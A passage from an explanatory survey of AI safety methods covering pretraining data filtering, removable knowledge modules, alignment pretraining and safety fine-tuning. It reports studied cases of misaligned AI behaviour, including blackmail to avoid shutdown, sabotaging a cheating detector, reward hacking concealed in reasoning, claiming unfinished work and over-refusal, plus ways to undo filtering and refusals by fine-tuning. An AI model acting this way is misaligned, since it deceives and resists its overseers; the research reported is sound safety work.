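Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of these models' training data, so resistance to that much retraining is impressive only compared with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data.

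They also tested protein language models, a field where the data is easy to get. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein, much as a text model predicts words. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered ones on the sequences they had missed. The largest filtered model needed 12 to 20 hours of fine-tuning on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79, to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins. By the $6ND$ formula, that is under half a percent of its pre-training compute.

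Filtering therefore protects best where the missing text is hard to collect. It would stop a casual user who downloads a model, but a funded group with its own experts could probably undo it.

### Developers' own filters

Many large developers say they filter pre-training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Anthropic published a trial that year in which Yanda Chen and colleagues used classifiers to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites that trial and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering whole documents can suppress such knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual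 content for safety, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must either discard a whole page because of one bad paragraph or keep the paragraph with the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to learn anything truly dangerous, so they chose medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology.

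A small classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to estimate whether it is medical, since a word like "virus" could also be about computers. The milder version of the method leaves medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, as is often done with agents' tool outputs. The stronger version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

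With the stronger version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The models spanned only about a 100-fold range of compute, so the 1/7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolation. Exam questions are a fairer test than text prediction, because the method intervenes directly on the loss. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly, but the filtered models' scores in other sciences and the humanities did not change.

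A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. It probably learned to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

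Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that looks at all suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering produces one model that lacks the knowledge for everybody, including vaccine researchers. Giving them a more knowledgeable version would take a second training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single run, building on work on "gradient routing" by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2024. They add small extra networks, called modules, to each feed-forward layer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's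 output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main network, which is always on, and the others are modules that $m_i$ switches on (1) or off (0).

During each batch of virology text, the virology module is on and training updates it. Training updates the rest of the model in only some of these batches, half of them in the main experiment. Most of what is specific to virology should therefore end up in the module. During some ordinary batches, a random module is also on, so that the main network learns to work with or without a module. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from the public version of the model and keeps it in the version for approved users.

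The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, and the method needed one training run instead of five. It also worked far better than filtering when only part of the sensitive text had been labelled, as is usual with web data.

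The evidence on retraining is more limited. The team's attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and the team expects more data or compute to restore part of the knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but trains the model to use it only when the assistant's turn starts with a special marker. The company's software adds the marker for approved users, and the model refuses anyone who pastes the marker into a prompt. This could work for a model on a company's own servers, but if the weights were public, anyone could put the marker in the right place.

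### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published a comparison of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without data removal. During training, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with the amount of post-training. It traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot AI removed both before the open release but kept general coding tasks.

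Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the agent chooses. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
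| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 points higher for the version without the removal.

The likely reason is that the removal came late. The Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, whose weights were already public according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so pre-training had finished long before. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions changes to the "training corpus" and reinforcement-learning environments, while Maier specifies mid-training data. Moonshot AI may have gone back to a checkpoint from before K3's mid-training, or it may have continued next-token training on the finished K3 with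 cleaned data. Either way, the model had already been trained on whatever security text was in K3's pre-training corpus.

K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor test of the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*. It shows that a model with that background can become good at writing exploits from general coding practice alone. This is unsurprising, since finding a flaw to exploit is close to finding a bug to fix. Also filtering K3's pre-training text might have lowered the score further, but the skill depends so much on ordinary programming that I would not expect filtering to work as well as it did for biology facts.

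Moonshot AI said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that were more capable in cyberattacks than what is already available. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard the cuts may have been enough, but the model is still a capable tool for attackers, and anyone can download it and train it further.

### Lost uses

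The same knowledge is often useful for defence. Moonshot AI argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews. Removing security data from training also makes a model worse at this defensive work.

Developers of closed models have reasonable ways to give approved users access to the missing knowledge. They can switch on a module for those users, or let them use a filtered model with a restricted library of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the second option, which makes use of a weakness of filtering, that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in text it is given. Rathi and Radford add that a developer could train the missing material back in at moderate cost. None of this helps much with open-weight models, because an attacker can restore the knowledge by the same means as an honest researcher.

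*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that the same tools can be used for censorship. A keyword list can remove text about a historical event as easily as text about a pathogen, and a classifier can remove a viewpoint. If a developer releases the filtered dataset, others may train on it without knowing what is missing. Openness about the filter would help, but a developer can hardly publish the most dangerous text it found. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but not the data they had filtered out.

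### Knowledge that can be inferred

A model may infer some of the filtered-out knowledge from the data that remains. In Roland and colleagues' test on children's stories, a model that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through its training, because other stories had taught it most of what it needed.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. In their 3-billion-parameter model, filtering clearly weakened predictions about how mutations affect retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. Filtering tended to do the most damage on the families that unfiltered models predicted best, so the small effect on influenza may be partly because unfiltered models predicted it less well. A developer that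 checked only the average over all viruses would have overestimated the protection against influenza.

Rathi and Radford point to a related problem with classifiers. A classifier finds text about a subject, but the text that most improves a skill may be about something else. Facts that appear in only a few specialised papers are easier to keep out than skills that a model can build from general science or programming.

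### Larger models

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened with model size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Filtering could still become less effective as models grow further, since a better model needs fewer examples to learn something.

Larger filtered models can still know more than smaller ones, even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. In the protein experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. With viral proteins filtered out of the training data, it still rose by 0.071. Because a model's danger depends on what it can do, a larger filtered model can be more dangerous than a smaller one despite the wider gap.

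The studies also disagree about retraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their pre-training, to recover the filtered knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. All these models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn from the few dangerous documents the filter misses or from a handful found with a search tool.

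Agents already search routinely in 2026, so the most pressing weakness of filtering seems to be that a model can still use dangerous information in text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring when an agent can read hundreds of papers and put together a procedure that none of them contains.

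## Teaching good behaviour before post-training

Filtering limits what a model knows. Developers can also use pre-training text to influence how a model tends to act, such as whether it goes along with harmful requests or hides mistakes.

The idea depends on tendencies learned from trillions of tokens partly surviving the much shorter training that follows. On one account, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, and post-training mostly selects and adjusts one of them to be the assistant. Many AI characters in films and novels lie or resist being switched off. In a situation that post-training did not cover, the model may fall back on behaviour learned from such stories.

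Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI agent could sabotage cancer research. The model took the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want, much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently taught the model to behave well as Claude more than as an AI system in general. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also cites theoretical work suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pre-training behaviour.

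### Rewriting, refusing and labelling

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to make use of harmful web pages instead of just deleting them. They scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated the harmful ones in four ways:

- **Rewriting with context.** A language model rewrote pages as lessons, podcasts and similar formats that explain what is wrong with the content. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, above a login prompt. The new version was a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
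- **Refusal dialogues.** The worst pages became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why.
- **Moral education.** The model turned these dialogues into ordinary web articles about the same ethical points.
- **Warning tags.** The team inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, so the model learned to expect the marker near such text.

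The tags are useful when the finished model generates text. A method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

The team tested the treatments on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After post-training that included safety examples, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The team then briefly fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals even though it is unrelated to safety.

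| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The last figure appears to depend on SafeBeam as well as the training data. A model that saw the tags only in fine-tuning still answered about 30% of harmful requests, which suggests that learning the association early made it more durable.

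### Why toxic text can help

It is surprising that the model trained only on safe pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a possible explanation. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal vectors. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

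$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If a model has seen little abusive text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with another, such as the one for slang. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also damage its use of slang. In a very small artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare concept's direction overlapped less with those of other concepts as they added examples of it.

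They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of the cleaned web corpus C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table compares a model trained without 4chan text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The scores measure the toxicity of the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
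|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic before steering but easier to correct. Weak steering hardly affected its predictions of ordinary text, though strong steering made them much worse. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. The best share of 4chan text for a larger model could be very different.

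The benefit was smallest for supervised fine-tuning, at less than two points. That may be because the fine-tuning data was mainly general instructions, so the model learned little from it about avoiding abuse.

These results do not contradict the case *Deep Ignorance* makes for filtering. A model has to recognise abuse to avoid it, but it can refuse to help with a biological weapon without knowing how to make one.

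### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including several members of the *Safety Pretraining* team, varied when the treatments began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model got the treated data from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of training, then got the treated data. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

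The best starting point depended on how the software chose each token. With ordinary sampling from the ten most likely tokens, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe base model.

With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages, probably because the model had more practice linking the marker to harmful text. The exception was an attack in which an algorithm searched for strings of characters that would make the model comply. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted it better.

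A later start also meant fewer treated tokens, so the experiment varied the amount of treated data as well as the timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more treated data did not consistently make models safer. But the error bars for ordinary sampling come from sampling the same models repeatedly, not from repeated training runs, so the difference between 20% and 60% may be due to chance. Starting early did not harm general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the earliest start and between 35.6% and 36.7% for the others.

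### Stories about AI systems

What people write about AI may shape a model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly when it is told that it is an AI assistant.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first used ordinary data. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the pre-training documents to remove most text about AI. The other two used the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces an important choice. The AI acts well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

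The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The team had generated training documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and similar sources, with an average of about 2,800 good examples per question. It generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters.

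| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The textbook results suggest that the model learned more than the right answers for particular situations. But they are only a modest test of generalisation, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on related subjects.

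All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When asked in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

Oddly, the model trained on stories of bad AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary data, though more than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a tendency the model has seen often may be easier to correct in post-training, as in the 4chan experiment. If so, encountering AI dilemmas may matter as well as how the stories end. But when the team added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

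The good examples also worked when added late. Using them only in mid-training, roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, gave most of the benefit. When they were added only at the end, in a further 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. These figures are probably for tests without the system prompt. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model and revise the documents without repeating pre-training.

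Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven benchmarks of general ability. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but some scores fell further. The score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74% when the good examples appeared throughout training, and the MMLU score fell from 53% to 47% when they came late. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

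### Values may need an earlier start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that adding good examples late was not enough to teach values. They wrote a list of principles and had a language model comment in the first person on about 10% of the pre-training documents, judging each by those principles. If a museum's website described how smugglers bribed customs officers, the model might comment that this is worthwhile history but that helping someone bribe an official today would be wrong. They put a marker for the assistant before each comment so that post-training could connect the assistant to the same voice.

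The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's data included the comments throughout pre-training, and another's included the same comments only at the end. On two-option moral dilemmas unlike those in the training data, the first model chose the risky action 19 points less often than the second, which did no better than a model trained without comments. For smaller models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points. But adding the comments only at the end worked at least as well as including them throughout against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

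Tice's and Minder's teams may have reached different conclusions about timing partly because their tests differed. Many of Tice's questions closely resembled the synthetic documents, so recent exposure could help a lot. Minder's dilemmas required the model to apply its principles to new kinds of situations. The growing gap is a reason to repeat the experiment with larger models, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

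The early comments also helped less when the post-training answers were written in a different voice, so a pre-training team using this method has to coordinate with the team that writes the fine-tuning data.

### Written principles in mid-training

Anthropic uses a related method for its own models. Before teaching a base model to chat, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for Claude) and on stories about AI systems acting well. They then tested it as an agent that reads a company's emails, which show that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

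The team also compared training on documents with training on conversations containing the same information. Documents taught the model what the constitution says better than conversations did. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so knowing it seemed to affect behaviour.

In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model less harmful. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that those models are much better aligned. But it changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in production models came from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not think the method would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

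A team at Google DeepMind had more trouble with the same approach in 2026. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain good traits, then on conversations that demonstrated those traits. Training on the documents improved results on most of four tests, which covered long conversations and agentic tasks, while training on the conversations improved results on all four.

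The team spent many weeks on failed attempts, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pre-trained checkpoint seemed to work better than starting from a model that could already chat. Some early versions could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

Repetition in the training data caused another problem. When the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when requests were vague, the model began doing so even when the question was "What is 1+1?". That mistake came from the training conversations, but the team suspects that documents can have a similar effect if they show a trait in every situation.

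### After heavy reinforcement learning

None of these experiments tested whether the effects survive the large amounts of reinforcement learning used to improve frontier models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this, using Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents and a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about AI acting well, another on the same amount about AI acting badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

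On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked as expected, though all scored higher than the original models and the gaps were smaller. On five of seven other tests, which were mostly conversational, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. The copy trained on bad examples did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither, so training on AI dilemmas may again have mattered more than how the dilemmas ended.

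The three copies did not differ significantly on average across the agentic tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

This is strong evidence against treating multiple-choice results from small models as predictions about agents. A two-option question presents the model with an ethical choice and describes both actions. An agent repairing our museum's website would have to notice for itself that editing the tests is cheating, perhaps after fifty steps of ordinary work. The questions measure whether a model can identify and prefer the good option when it sees one, which is useful to know but is a much easier task.

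The amount of text alone probably does not explain OpenAI's result, since the 340 million tokens were not far below the 500 million that worked late in training for Tice and colleagues. The lack of safety training may matter more. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning aimed at good conduct, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents were also different, focusing on principles and the reasons for them.

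The choice of test may also explain part of the disagreement. In OpenAI's experiments, good examples clearly beat bad ones on only one chat test, a blackmail scenario adapted from the same earlier research as Anthropic's. Blackmail by an AI facing shutdown resembles the plot of a story, so training on stories may be unusually effective against it. Anthropic also saw improvements on a broader automated assessment, but no separate group has yet tested Anthropic's documents after heavy reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics.

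Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now suggests that reinforcement learning on long tasks "may be the most critical source of misalignment". In a follow-up with NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Young and others tried to contain such misalignment instead of preventing it. During mid-training, they trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only after a special marker. They report that this can keep misalignment from spreading to the model's normal behaviour.

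### A few examples against millions of tokens

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides principles learned in mid-training. Their models, with up to 110 billion parameters, played dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trade route. In the main experiment, they mid-trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

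Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time, so mid-training had determined its choice where the fine-tuning examples favoured neither. But when the team replaced just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, the profit-trained copy's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. The drop may have been larger for the charter because "choose the cheapest" is much simpler to learn than a charter with seven clauses.

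Mid-training also only partly taught the rules that fine-tuning left out. After fine-tuning on examples covering five of the seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents only described these two clauses and gave no examples of dispatchers following them. This is a problem because the method is mainly meant to guide behaviour in situations that developers cannot demonstrate.

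Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a test with another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

The setting is artificial, but it is quite realistic for contradictory examples to make up 2% of the data. In the Terminal-Bench audit, cheating accounted for more than 2% of the K2-Horizon flagship's passes, and reinforcement learning would have rewarded it.

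A developer might not notice the change by talking to the model. One copy followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13%, but their knowledge of its clauses was about equal, and they were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit.

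## Safety training and testing after pre-training

Developers do most of their safety training in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By then they can see how the model behaves and correct particular faults. But later training can easily undo these corrections, and testing the model in conversation may not show how it behaves as an agent.

### Refusing and answering safely

The simplest method is to add examples to the fine-tuning data that pair a harmful request with a short, polite refusal. Too many of these examples teach a model to react to alarming words. For instance, an overcautious model may refuse to tell a visitor using our museum's assistant how smugglers got brandy past customs, even though the visitor just wants to learn some history. Developers test for this mistake, called over-refusal, with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

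Refusal training also makes the model guess what the user intends. A question about how distress flares burn could come from a sailor or an arsonist. For GPT-5, Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced safe completions in 2025, which shift the judgement from the request to the answer. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$, and the reward is

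$$r = h \times s$$

A response that gives dangerous instructions receives no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal receives little. A general explanation of how flares work, with advice on storing them, can score well on both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and that their remaining mistakes were less serious.

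### A recipe with its scores

In 2024 Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called rule-based rewards. Their policy sorted requests into those to refuse briefly, those to decline with sympathy (such as requests about self-harm) and those to answer. They broke a good response down into simple statements, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

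$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. The team chose the weights $w_i$ so that synthetic answers that followed the policy outscored those that broke it. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

| Reinforcement learning with | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless borderline prompts answered |
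|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 87% | 98% |
| Human safety ratings added | nearly 100% | about 85% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97% | 97% |

Human ratings made the model safe mainly by making it refuse more. The rules removed most of the harmful answers while rarely making the model refuse harmless requests, and changing the policy meant editing the rules instead of collecting new ratings. But OpenAI wrote both the policy and the test prompts, so the scores measure how well the model learned OpenAI's rules.

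K2-Horizon and its predecessor show a similar trade-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, *K2-V2*'s model scored 0.967 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.637 for answering harmless requests, while the K2-Horizon flagship scored 0.918 and 0.800. Both averaged 0.901 over the whole chat safety suite. Refusals can also inflate other scores. On leading questions about the United Arab Emirates, the older model scored higher for neutrality partly because it declined 29.5% of them, and refusals counted as neutral.

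### Reasoning from a written policy

Rule-based rewards apply a policy without showing it to the model. In deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in December 2024, the model learns the text of the policy and reasons about it before answering. The method has four steps:

1. A reasoning model with no safety training answers prompts with the relevant part of the policy in front of it.
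2. A second model, which also sees the policy, discards poor answers.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the second model judges to follow the policy.

In the last step, the judge does not see the reasoning. If it did, the model could learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

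Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to deception in 2025. Their policy forbade covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious cases remained.

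Developers can also build training tasks around deception they find in testing. OpenAI found that o3 often claimed to have done work it hadn't done. When training GPT-5, OpenAI created tasks that the model could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When testers asked about images they had removed from the prompt, o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%. In conversations typical of real use, the share of deceptive responses fell less, from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

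Penalising a model's written reasoning can backfire. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating on coding tasks kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it, which made the cheating harder to detect than before training.

### Refusals depend on their first words

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model may need to change very little to start refusing. More than 96% of a Llama 2 chat model's refusals began with one of a few stock phrases. When the researchers made the base model, which has no safety training, begin its answers with one of these phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training had therefore mostly changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, and a base model continues a refusal sensibly once it has started one.

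This makes refusals fragile, because any attack that gets past the opening words meets little further resistance. To fix this, the researchers trained the model on answers that begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal. This training reduced the success rate of attacks that bypassed the first ten tokens from about 50% to about 3%.

Newer models have a related weakness in agent tasks. The K2 Team found that its flagship model detected danger mainly from explicit wording and often missed it when the actions themselves were harmful.

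### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A company that adapts a chat model to its own work may accidentally remove safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
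| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |

The instructions used in fine-tuning nearly always call for a helpful answer, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin with a helpful response to any kind of request. In 2024 the team found that fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first tokens most, and that limiting changes to those tokens preserved much of the safety. Mixing in refusals also helped but did not restore the original rates. Maini and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows that models from 2025 have the same problem as Llama 2. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the new data has nothing to do with safety.

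### Narrow bad training can spread

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for dictators and the view that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

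A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for the code to teach a class on security. The code itself apparently mattered less than what it implied about the assistant's intentions. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened a malicious character that the model had already learned from pre-training text. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this later in 2025. They identified a direction in the model's internal vectors that was active on text involving such characters and controlled the misalignment. They also reversed the misalignment by training the model on about 120 good examples.

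Betley's team had chosen the bad data deliberately, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that ordinary reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own tasks that allowed these cheats. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

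Standard safety training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in many agentic tasks. In one respect this is worse than misbehaving everywhere, because a tester who only chatted with the model would miss the problem. The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because cheating no longer implied bad intentions.

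### Returning to earlier habits

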